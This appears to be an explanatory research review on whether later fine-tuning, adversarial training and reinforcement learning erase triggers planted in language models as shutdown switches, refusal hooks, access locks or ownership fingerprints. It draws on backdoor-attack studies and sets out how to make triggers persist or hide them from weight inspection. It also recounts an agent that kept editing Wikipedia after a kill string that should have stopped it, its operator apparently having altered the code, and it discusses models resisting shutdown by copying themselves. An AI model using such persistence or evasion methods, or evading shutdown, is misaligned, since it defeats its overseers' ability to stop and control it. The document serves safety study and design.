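# Does robustness training erase weaknesses planted in AI models as control hooks?

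## What is a control hook, and why would anyone plant one?

A control hook is a weakness or hidden response that developers deliberately leave in an AI model so that they can later stop, restrict, identify or test it. Most hooks depend on a trigger, which is a word, phrase, pattern or condition that sets off the hidden response. The model behaves normally on everything else. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and they have mostly studied it as something attackers plant in other people's models. Developers might plant one in their own model because nobody can yet guarantee how a large model will behave, and a hook gives them one more way to intervene.

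Suppose a company trains a model to halt whenever it reads a secret phrase, and the phrase works every time on release day. Over the next year, the company trains the model to write better code and adjusts its manner to suit users. It also finds prompts that make the model misbehave, trains those failures away, and removes some of the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Nobody tests the phrase during that year, so when an engineer needs to halt the model, nobody knows whether the phrase still works.

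Wikipedia's volunteer editors met a version of this problem in March 2026. An autonomous agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, was writing articles against the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that an editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems refuse to continue, and the agent stopped. About a week later, the agent was answering questions on its talk page when another editor posted the same string. This time it carried on and complained about the editor's conduct. Gizmodo reported only that the kill switch failed. That second editor searched the agent's public code and found signs that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

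That string was probably never a trained trigger. A 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave it to developers so they could test how their software handles a refusal. Anthropic attributes refusals of this type to classifiers that check the text as it streams out, and lists refusals by the model itself separately. An operator could therefore stop the string from working without altering the model, perhaps by filtering it out of the input. Anthropic could also withdraw the string, and had done so by May 2026, according to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Frichette had warned that anyone able to insert the string into text that Claude reads could halt it.

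Much current work on kill switches also concerns controls outside the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources. A trained hook is part of the model, which is useful if somebody copies the model because the copy includes the hook, but later training can alter it.

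### How a planted trigger works

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training sets the weights, and further training changes them. A planted behaviour, such as halting on a particular phrase, is spread across weights that also affect the model's other behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, he puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target so that the model agrees with the user. After training, the model tells a user who suggests Quito that the capital of Peru is Lima, but it agrees with Quito when the phrase comes before the question. Ordinary use gives no hint of the phrase, so someone who did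 not know it would have to guess it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark for backdoors with helpful purposes, treat the general case as a function with two branches. In simpler notation than theirs:

$$
h(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{when } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ m(x) & \text{when it does not} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *h(x)* is the output of the model with the hook in it, *p(x)* is the planted response and *m(x)* is the model's normal output. In a trained model, the network learns both the test for the trigger and the planted response, rather than having them written in as program code. The developer teaches them by training the model on a mix of ordinary inputs with ordinary answers and triggered inputs with the planted answer. Routine updates after that usually contain only the ordinary examples.

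The main measurement is the activation rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Papers on attacks call it the attack success rate, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. How often the behaviour appears without the trigger also matters, because a shutdown hook that fires without its phrase halts the model in the middle of a customer's work. Accuracy on ordinary inputs matters too, because the owner would notice a large drop and the backdoor would then be of little use. Khilar's models kept an accuracy of about 0.88.

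### What happens to a model after planting

Training compares the model's output with a target and boils the error down to one number, the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$
\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})
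$$

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the size of the step. A training run repeats this many times. Nothing in the rule spares a weight because a hook depends on it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply examples of good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. In preference-based methods, people rank several answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce answers that score well. The last two methods are often combined. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* describes the usual arrangement, in which a second model learns to predict human rankings and then supplies the scores.

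In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. This is the best-known kind of robustness training, a term for methods for making a model behave well under hostile conditions. A variant called latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of the input. Unlearning is training meant to remove a specific piece of knowledge or behaviour.

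A developer may use all of these on one model within months. Robustness training and unlearning matter most here because both are meant to remove unwanted behaviour, and a training program cannot distinguish a hidden response that the developer wants from one that an attacker planted.

### The kinds of hook

A shutdown trigger makes a model stop what it is doing, while a milder refusal trigger makes it decline certain requests but keep running. Li and colleagues trace refusal triggers to BackdoorAlign, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues. A company that hosts a model plants a secret trigger during safety training so that it can still enforce its safety policy after a customer fine-tunes the model.

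With an access lock, by contrast, the model withholds some ability until the user supplies a key, as in the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues described in 2024. If later training damages the lock, the key may stop working for people entitled to use it, or people without the key may gain access to the ability.

An ownership mark is a secret prompt that draws out an identifiable answer, so that a developer can show that somebody else's product is a copy of its model. Adi and colleagues proposed using backdoors this way in 2018. An ownership mark can be weakened considerably and still be useful. If the prompt draws out the answer 30% of the time and unrelated models never give that answer, the owner can still argue that the model was copied, whereas a shutdown trigger that works 30% of the time is close to useless.

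Tripwires are planted weaknesses whose use reveals an attack or another unwanted event. For example, researchers have put trapdoors into image classifiers. These flaws attract programs searching for a way to fool the classifier, which exposes the programs.

The remaining kind of hook is a natural flaw rather than a planted one. Every large model fails on some inputs, and a developer who finds such a flaw can leave it unpatched and keep it in reserve. This requires no influence over training, which is an advantage if the model is already finished. But adversarial training is designed to find exactly this kind of flaw.

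### Intact, weakened, suppressed or erased

Later training can leave a hook in one of four conditions.

| Outcome | Activation rate | What it takes to get the behaviour back |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | About what it was at planting | Nothing |
| Weakened | Lower, but well above that of a model that never had the hook | Some extra training on triggered examples |
| Suppressed | Near zero | Very little, because the behaviour is still in the weights |
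| Erased | Near zero | Planting it again from the start |

A tester cannot tell the last two apart from the activation rate. They have to try to bring the behaviour back, for instance by training the model briefly on a few triggered examples and checking whether it picks up the behaviour faster than a model that never had it and gets the same training. Many papers report a low activation rate as removal without running this test.

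Research on unlearning has the same ambiguity. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of unlearning: a model stops showing some knowledge, its internal representation of that knowledge fades, or it becomes equivalent to a model that never trained on the material. None of the methods they survey achieves the third. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats suppression as the practical fallback, because real removal may require changing every weight and is hard to guarantee even then. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) objects to using the term when a model has only learned to refuse a question or give a substitute answer.

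How much the difference between suppressing and erasing a trigger matters depends on who owns the trigger. In an emergency, a shutdown phrase fails either way. But if the developer discovers the fault beforehand, a suppressed phrase takes little effort to revive. That is a drawback for a company trying to remove an attacker's backdoor from its model, because the attacker can also revive a suppressed backdoor with little effort.

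### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a very capable AI system might carry a deliberate weakness began as speculation. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) considers systems with human-level or superhuman ability and defines an "Achilles Heel" by four properties: implantability (developers can introduce it by design or training), stability (it stays in the system over time), impairment (it causes failures in niche situations) and subtlety (it does little or no harm in typical ones). Casper hypothesizes that a system can succeed at pursuing goals and still have such a weakness, so even a superintelligent system could stably keep one. The hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build a system of that level with such a flaw.

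The flaws Casper had in mind are mistakes in reasoning about decisions, such as a system's belief that it is running inside a simulation. A system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid that, which makes a reliable off-switch hard to build. But if the system believes that simulators are watching and could end the simulation when they disapprove, it has a reason to behave as they would like, because it believes it cannot block that off-switch.

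Casper himself saw that the weaknesses might not be stable. A system that never notices its simulators stepping in may gradually stop believing in them. More generally, a system that learns about its weakness may be able to correct for it. Most of the weaknesses also would not pass by default to a new system that the original one builds. Of his nine candidates, Casper considers four particularly at risk of instability and none immune. He argues from known paradoxes and reports no experiments, so the stability that a control hook most depends on is still a conjecture in his paper.

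A blog post by Chen (2024), *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, proposed a version of the idea that a developer could try with existing models. Chen formally defines a backdoor using two datasets, the model's training set *D* and a second set *D′* whose answers the developer is free to choose. A backdoor for *D′* exists if some setting of the weights gives the right answer on everything in both. Since the answers in *D′* can be anything, one of them can be a command that ends the program. The developer can then use a few rare pieces of text as an emergency switch that makes the model issue the command for its own shutdown. The same method could force a model to run a check on itself, such as a test for lying.

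Chen was attracted by the secrecy of backdoors. Theoretical work suggests that they are computationally hard to detect, and Chen concluded that even a model able to inspect its own weights could not find one. That conclusion is too strong for triggers that developers install by ordinary fine-tuning. Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models by comparing the weights of a suspect model with those of its original and a few clean variants. When Khilar also trained the model to keep the statistic that revealed the trigger low, recovery fell to 0 of 2, which shows that a trigger can be hidden from this method with deliberate effort.

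Chen conceded that the switch has three limits. A model that resists shutdown may already have copied itself to other computers, or split itself across many, and the switch stops only the copy or part that reads the trigger. Ordinary text might set the switch off by accident, so the trigger should be something that almost never occurs in normal English. Retraining can also remove the switch. Chen thought this would be easy, and worried that a self-improving model could train the switch away.

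Chen conceded that retraining would likely remove a planted weakness, which conflicts with Casper's hypothesis that a capable system could keep it. Neither had tested their prediction.

### What research on malicious backdoors can and cannot tell a developer

Few experiments test triggers planted for safety, and most of what we know about how long triggers last comes from work on attacks. That work is relevant because the mechanism is the same. Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, with an attacker choosing the response. The weights could be the same if a developer chose the response instead. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* uses planted triggers to represent a model that behaves well during training and differently once in use. Researchers also train sleeper agents, which are test models that behave normally until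 a trigger appears, to see whether safety training removes the hidden behaviour.

Anyone who wants a control hook to last has to read the scores in this literature in reverse. When a paper reports that a defence failed to clean a model, the planted weakness survived, which is the result they want.

Research on backdoor attacks can mislead when applied to control hooks. Many attack papers test defences designed to destroy backdoors, so their results overstate the threat to a hook from routine updates, which have no such purpose. The results can also make a hook look more dependable than it is. A paper can fairly say that a backdoor survived if it still works half the time, since that may be useful to an attacker, but an emergency stop has to work on the first try.

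The largest difference is that a developer can maintain the trigger. An attacker usually gets only one chance to plant it, while a developer can test it after every update and plant it again if it has faded. Planting takes little data or time. Li and colleagues used 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples, and training took from a little over two minutes to about four, depending on the model. A company that still controls its model can therefore easily restore an erased hook, provided that somebody checks. The advantage ends when the company loses control of the weights through an open release, a theft or a sale to a customer who does the next round of training. The developer can then no longer repair the hook, and findings about attackers' triggers apply to the developer's own with little adjustment.

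## Why does further training leave some triggers intact and wear others away?

The data used in routine updates rarely contains a hook's trigger, so training seldom acts on the planted response directly. It can still change the response in two ways. Most training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, including the weights behind the hook. Triggered and ordinary inputs also share many weights, so training on ordinary inputs changes the output on triggered ones too. Weight decay is negligible at the settings people use for fine-tuning, so whether a hook survives depends mostly on the shared weights.

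### How training on one input changes the output on another

Suppose the hook is a refusal trigger. Let *f(x)* be the model's score for refusing input *x* minus its score for complying, so that the model tends to refuse when *f(x)* is positive. One step of training on ordinary examples *x₁*, *x₂* and so on changes this number on a triggered input *x\** by roughly

$$
\Delta f(x^*) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x^*, x_i)\, g_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad K(x^*, x_i) = \nabla f(x^*) \cdot \nabla f(x_i)
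$$

*η* is the step size, or learning rate, and the sum runs over the training examples. *∇f(xᵢ)* is the gradient of the output on example *i*, not of the loss. *K* multiplies two such gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when they depend on entirely different weights, and negative when a change that raises one output lowers the other. The loss gradient *gᵢ* is the rate at which the loss on example *i* changes as *f(xᵢ)* rises. It is close to zero when the model already gives the answer in the training data.

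Training on the examples moves the weights by −*η* times the sum of *gᵢ∇f(xᵢ)*. A small movement of the weights changes the output on *x\** by the product of that movement and *∇f(x\*)*. Substituting the first expression into the second gives the formula.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small steps. Over a long run the gradients change, and many training programs rescale the step for each weight separately. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which hooks are at risk of being erased than for predicting an activation rate.

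The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) consider ordinary data that varies in only some directions, and a trigger that shifts the input in a direction in which the data doesn't vary. They prove that a learner with enough triggered examples will fit both the ordinary data and the backdoor, which they describe as learning "two classifiers in one". If the model has many more dimensions than the data varies in, a random direction is good enough for the trigger.

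Their theorems are about planting the trigger, but the formula also applies to later training. If the trigger adds *t* to an input *x*, the output is *w·x + w·t*, where *w* is the vector of weights. Ordinary examples have no component along *t*, so training on them never changes *w·t*. The hook can still fail, because training can change *w·x* until it outweighs *w·t*. Features also overlap much more in large networks, so a trigger in a language model is unlikely to have a direction that no other feature uses.

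### Two illustrations with invented numbers

With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, weight decay alone barely shrinks a model's weights during fine-tuning. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.00002 × 0.01, or 0.9999998. After 3,000 steps, each weight is still about 99.94% of its original size. Halving it would take about 3.5 million steps, far more than a fine-tuning run uses.

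For the effect of shared weights, suppose that the refusal trigger has a margin of 8, meaning that *f(x\*)* is 8. A company then decides that its model refuses too many borderline requests and trains it to comply. This moves *f* on ordinary inputs down by 10. Call the share of that movement that carries over to triggered inputs the overlap:

$$
\text{new margin} = \text{old margin} - \text{overlap} \times \text{movement on ordinary inputs}
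$$

The margin falls to 7 when the overlap is 0.1, so the hook survives, but to −1 when the overlap is 0.9, so the hook is lost. The margin reaches zero at an overlap of 0.8.

Now suppose the model already complied with those requests in nearly the words of the training data. The loss gradients are then close to zero, and ordinary outputs move by perhaps 0.5. Even with an overlap of 0.9, the margin falls only to 7.55.

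The activation rate changes little until the margin is small. If the two scores are the usual logarithmic ones and the model picks between the two responses in proportion to their probabilities, it gives the planted response 99.97% of the time at a margin of 8, 95% at 3, 73% at 1, and 27% at −1. A developer who only counts how often the phrase works could see almost no difference after a hook has lost more than half of its margin, then lose the hook in the next update. Measuring the probability of the planted response would give an earlier warning.

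### What should make a hook last

Whether a trigger survives depends on the overlap, the original margin and how far the new data moves the model's ordinary outputs. A developer can increase the margin by training the hook more thoroughly. How far the outputs move depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how much the new data differs from what the model already does. Teaching a model a few facts about a company's products should change most outputs very little, while training it to talk like a pirate, as researchers did in work on sleeper agents, changes nearly every word it writes.

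The direction of the new training also matters, because high overlap endangers a hook only when that training opposes the planted response. In the illustration, the hook was a refusal and the company trained the model against refusing. Had it trained the model to refuse more, the same overlap would have strengthened the hook. An attack called P-Trojan is designed to make the new training and the planted response agree.

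Trigger length should matter because it affects how much the input overlaps with the new training data. Adding three words to a long request leaves most of the input unchanged, and the model probably processes it much as it would without them. An input whose trigger is longer than the request should have less in common with the training examples.

### Trigger length and activation patterns

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, tested this with malicious triggers. They trained models to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Then, acting as a defender who does not know the trigger, they retrained the models on 20 harmful questions paired with refusals, adding 400 ordinary conversations for the two Llama 2 models. Some triggers were short, either three unrelated words or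 a three-word phrase, and others were longer than the question.

They also recorded the model's internal activations on a question with the trigger and on the same question without it, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. This measure is closely related to *K*. When a layer multiplies incoming activations *a* by a matrix of weights, the gradient for that matrix is the product of *a* and an error signal *δ* that comes back from the output. For two inputs, the overlap within the layer is then

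$$
(a \cdot a')\,(\delta \cdot \delta')
$$

and Cao and colleagues recorded the activations that enter one such matrix in each layer. They measured one of the two factors in the overlap, though not the other.

The results below are for the smaller Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The similarity is from layer 20, and an epoch is one pass through the retraining data.

| Trigger | Similarity to the question without the trigger | Activation rate after planting | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs | After 7 epochs |
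|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 0.94 | 72.3% | 3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Short words | 0.87 | 94.7% | 42% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Long words | 0.52 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 76% | 51.3% |
| Long sentence | 0.46 | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |

After three and five epochs, the ranking of the triggers matches the formula exactly, with the backdoor surviving better the less a triggered question resembles the plain one inside the model. After seven epochs the two long triggers change places, so similarity at one layer doesn't fully explain survival. Cao and colleagues tested the limiting case by training models to answer harmful questions without a trigger, so that the planted behaviour and the retraining concerned the same kind of input. Three epochs of retraining cut the smaller Llama model's rate of harmful answers from more than 96% to zero.

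The table's comparison of short and long triggers mixes length with position, because the short ones came at the end of the question while the long ones were split between the start and the end. A further experiment tested the two separately on the same model, averaging over five styles of long trigger. After three epochs of retraining, triggers placed only at the end worked 40% of the time if they were 20 to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 76% of the time if they were 60 to 70 tokens long. Splitting the triggers between both ends raised these figures to 78.3% and 93.7%. For the shorter triggers, splitting helped about as much as added length did.

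Heavy retraining also damaged the model. After seven epochs, the long-sentence trigger in the larger Llama 2 model still worked 72% of the time, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, was 25% lower than the original model's. Someone who wants to wear away a long trigger without knowing what it is may have to accept a worse model.

One result doesn't fit the formula well. The smaller Llama model with the short-word trigger already refused 96.7% of harmful questions when the trigger was absent, so retraining it to refuse them should have changed little. Yet the retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor. This is likely because the loss depends on the exact wording. A model may refuse almost every time and still give a low probability to the particular refusal in the training data. Training on the 400 ordinary conversations also changed the model's weights. "The outputs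 already match" is therefore a stricter condition than it sounds, and a developer cannot assume that an update is harmless because the model's visible behaviour hardly changes.

Cao and colleagues worked only with triggers that unlock harmful answers. Their retraining taught the model to refuse the type of question the trigger was for, which is the opposite of the planted response. The same retraining would probably strengthen a developer's refusal trigger. Training the model to be more compliant would threaten that hook instead.

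A long trigger is also unreliable if an engineer only half-remembers it in an emergency. On the smaller Llama model, the long sentence worked 96.3% of the time when complete, 86.7% with a random quarter of its words missing, and 63.3% with half of them missing. None of its six phrases worked more than 6.7% of the time alone, so ordinary text is unlikely to set off such a hook by accident.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

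The gradient account explains how far an output moves, but not whether the mechanism behind the old output survives. If it does, a lost hook has been suppressed rather than erased. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined the internals of small models to find out what fine-tuning does to abilities they already had.

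In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the new data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one, and the evidence suggests it learned this shortcut. They call the small added step a wrapper. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, it went back to counting *a* and became worse at its new task.

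A second round of fine-tuning, back towards the original task, served as the revival test that separates suppression from erasure. Models whose original training had included plenty of *b* recovered their old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those trained with very little *b* took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

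A more realistic experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. At the start of this retraining, 12% of stories from two of the fine-tuned models had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps, the shares were 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories, so the gap is weak evidence by itself. The fine-tuned models' training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

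The learning rate affected how much of the old computation survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at one-tenth and one-hundredth of the original training rate. At the lower rate, the old computation was nearly always still visible inside the model. At the higher rate, it had faded in some cases, mainly when the model had seen little of the new task before. Gentle fine-tuning tends to add only a thin wrapper around the old computation, but heavier training may change the computation itself.

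These findings suggest that a control hook's durability depends on how the developer planted it. If the developer planted it early, during the model's main training, later fine-tuning may only lay a wrapper over it. The hook would then stop working but come back after a little training on triggered examples. If the developer planted it by fine-tuning, which takes much less compute, the hook may itself be a wrapper, a small link from the trigger to the model's existing ability to refuse or stop. Jain and colleagues warn that people can accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper when they fine-tune it for an unrelated purpose, and they could remove this type of hook the same way. The model would keep the underlying ability, so the developer would only have to restore the link. These are predictions from experiments on counting and storytelling, in which none of the models carried a planted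 trigger.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In fine-tuning on fixed examples, the data determines which outputs gain probability. In reinforcement learning the reward does, so a trait can spread or fade because it tends to accompany high reward, even if nobody rewards the trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the output, it reduces to

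$$
\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)
$$

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* scores how strongly a given output shows it, and *ω* is the probability of that output after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability. If each output either has the trait or lacks it, the equation becomes *ΔT = T(ω̄ − 1)*, where *ω̄* is the average of *ω* over the outputs that have the trait. If 2% of outputs stop early, and an update makes each of them half as likely, the rate falls by one percentage point. If no output stops early, *T* is zero and the rate cannot change.

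Soubki and colleagues confirmed this last point in a toy model that stores a separate list of probabilities for each prompt. A hook whose trigger never appears during training is fully protected only when prompts are independent, as they are in that toy model. The planted response is common on triggered prompts, so there is plenty for an update to change. The equation describes this change exactly but doesn't explain why training on other prompts would cause it. In a neural network, the cause is again the overlap between gradients.

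Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost all of them, including the wrong ones. Similarly, rewarding a model for finishing tasks may make it less inclined to stop in general, which could weaken its response to a shutdown trigger. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not test triggers.

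Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They focus mainly on misaligned traits, but a developer could use the same framework to study a trait they want to keep. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours reasoning about reward itself over habits suited to one task. If that is right, broad reinforcement learning might erode a shutdown hook more than narrow training does, because a model that stops usually forfeits the reward.

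Reinforcement learning threatens the hook more directly if the trigger appears during training and the planted response scores badly. Thorough training of the hook beforehand can then also help protect it. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight responses to a triggered prompt halt and receive the same low score, none is above average, so the prompt doesn't train the model against halting. At least one response fails to halt in less than 1% of groups of eight when the activation rate is 99.9%, but in 57% of groups when it is 90%. Each time this happens, the update reinforces the response that ignored the trigger.

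## Do triggers planted for good purposes survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Backdoor4Good provides the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues planted four behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained the models further on ordinary data. One trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests, another makes it answer in a fixed, friendly style, a third makes it output a string that identifies who configured it, and the fourth unlocks medical answers that it otherwise withholds. Each trigger is a marker in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's message.

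The planting worked well, with an activation rate of 1.00 in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour. The two exceptions were both in Gemma-2-9B, at 0.94 for style and 0.82 for access. Li and colleagues give the average as 0.97, although the rates they list average slightly more than 0.98. Without the trigger, the planted behaviours appeared less than 2% of the time on average. Ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and lengthening the trigger from 5 to 30 tokens made little difference. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that long triggers last better, because Li and colleagues tested the effect of length only at planting.

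They then fine-tuned the models again, either on Dolly, a public collection of general instructions and answers, or on code. The triggers often survived Dolly, but training on code weakened some of them. This fits the gradient account, since code is further from what a chat model normally writes and should change its outputs more. In certain models, the refusal trigger was more fragile than the others. When a trigger weakened, the planted behaviour appeared less often but did not start appearing in the wrong places, so a developer would not notice the damage without testing the trigger.

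Li and colleagues found that their triggers last best when the later training data leaves the system prompt alone, and fade when the data contains strong or competing system instructions. Triggers are therefore more likely to last for a company that controls the system prompt than for one whose customers write their own system prompts into the training data. The researchers measured activation rates but did not try to revive the weakened triggers, so their results don't show whether the lost behaviour was suppressed or erased.

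A developer may also want several hooks in one model. When Li and colleagues planted all four behaviours together, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 kept them at close to full strength. In Gemma-2-9B, the access trigger lost much of its effect while the other three kept working. The access trigger had been the weakest even when planted alone. It may also have conflicted with the refusal trigger, because it unlocks answers and the refusal trigger blocks them. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger behaviours, such as refusal, can override weaker ones. Developers who add a hook should therefore retest the existing ones.

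### A refusal trigger that has to withstand harmful training

Dolly and code are harmless data, but *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied customers who fine-tune a company's hosted model on harmful examples to stop it refusing. The company controls the training run, so it can add its own examples to the customer's data. Wang and colleagues added 11, each a harmful question with a safe answer, and put a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before each one. Once the model is in use, the company adds the same prefix to the start of every query, hidden from the customer.

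In the main experiment, the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful test questions that the model then answered without refusing.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After it, with no protection | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 safety examples and no prefix | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

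Further tests on the Llama model show that much of the protection depends on the prefix. When Wang and colleagues left it out of the queries, the model answered 26.2% of the harmful questions. Adding the prefix to the queries barely helped if the model had been trained on the plain safety examples, so the model has to learn to connect the prefix with safe answers during training. Without a prefix, it took 300 safety examples to get close to the same protection. The method also worked reasonably well when the customer mixed the 100 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. The model answered 10.6% of harmful questions when the ordinary examples were dialogue summaries and 6.9% when they were database queries, compared with 72% and 55.6% without protection.

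These are good results for a hook, but they are little evidence of how long one lasts. The company plants the trigger during the same fine-tuning that the trigger has to withstand, so the triggered examples reinforce the link while the harmful ones weaken refusal in general. The experiment shows that 11 triggered examples can keep the trigger working when trained alongside 100 harmful ones, but not that the trigger would survive a separate update months later. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work during the model's original safety training. A company that runs every fine-tuning job itself can avoid the problem by including the 11 examples each time, which added about two seconds per pass through the data in their set-up.

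### What several rounds of updates do

The evidence on whether triggers survive repeated updates comes from research on attacks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For most of their methods, the planted response was a sentence declining to answer, which makes the work more relevant to control hooks than most attack papers.

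They planted the triggers while training the models to label film reviews as positive or negative. In the first round of further training, the models saw clean reviews with the correct labels. In the second, they learned programming and mathematics, with some clean reviews mixed in. These are the activation rates for the two larger models:

| Type of trigger | Model | After planting | After round one | After round two |
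|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare words | Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Words chosen to be easy to plant | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Words chosen to be easy to plant | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan, designed to last | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

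The simple rare-word triggers were almost gone after one round, except in the smallest model, where they fell from 100% to 70%. The first round is a severe test because it repeats the task used for planting, with the same kind of input and no trigger. Most product updates would overlap less with the examples used to plant a hook. The edited weights stayed at the same level through both rounds, though they had only ever worked about half the time. One trigger in the Qwen model rose from 4% back to 17% without any triggered examples in the data, so the first round may have suppressed part of that backdoor instead of erasing it.

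Cui and colleagues also tested methods that prevent a model from forgetting old skills. They planted the P-Trojan trigger in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on programming and mathematics. When they updated all the weights and used no film reviews, activation fell to 67%. It stayed at 100% when they mixed clean reviews into the training data, a standard technique called replay. Freezing part of the model also kept activation at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other two approaches.

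They conclude that preserving a model's skills also preserves its backdoors. That would help developers who plant hooks, but the evidence covers only P-Trojan, whose trigger they chose so that learning to label reviews would reinforce it. The second round in the table replayed ordinary data for every type of trigger, and the easy-to-plant trigger in the Llama model still dropped from 77% to 29%. Replay is therefore not a dependable way to protect an ordinary hook.

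### Ownership marks after fine-tuning

Researchers have studied ownership marks longer than any other useful backdoor, starting with Adi and colleagues' 2018 proposal. Recent work on language models calls these marks fingerprints, and a typical one uses several secret prompts. Because a fingerprint is meant to identify a model after someone else has altered it, researchers routinely test whether fingerprints survive fine-tuning. They seldom run this test on other hooks.

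Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put six fingerprints into Qwen2.5-3B and fine-tuned the model on four datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), one of mathematics and one of French conversation. The last fingerprint in the table, PROSE, is their own.

| Fingerprint | What the owner looks for | Datasets after which it still identified the model |
|---|---|---|
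| Instructional Fingerprinting | The fixed answer to at least one of 8 secret prompts | 3 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | The fixed answers to at least two of 10 secret prompts | 2 of 4 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Unlikely answers to enough of 1,024 secret prompts | 0 of 4 |
| CTCC | A response that depends on how the turns of a conversation relate | 4 of 4 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | A statistical bias in word choice in answers about mathematics | 1 of 4 |
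| PROSE | Certain sentence structures in the conclusions of answers about mathematics | 4 of 4 |

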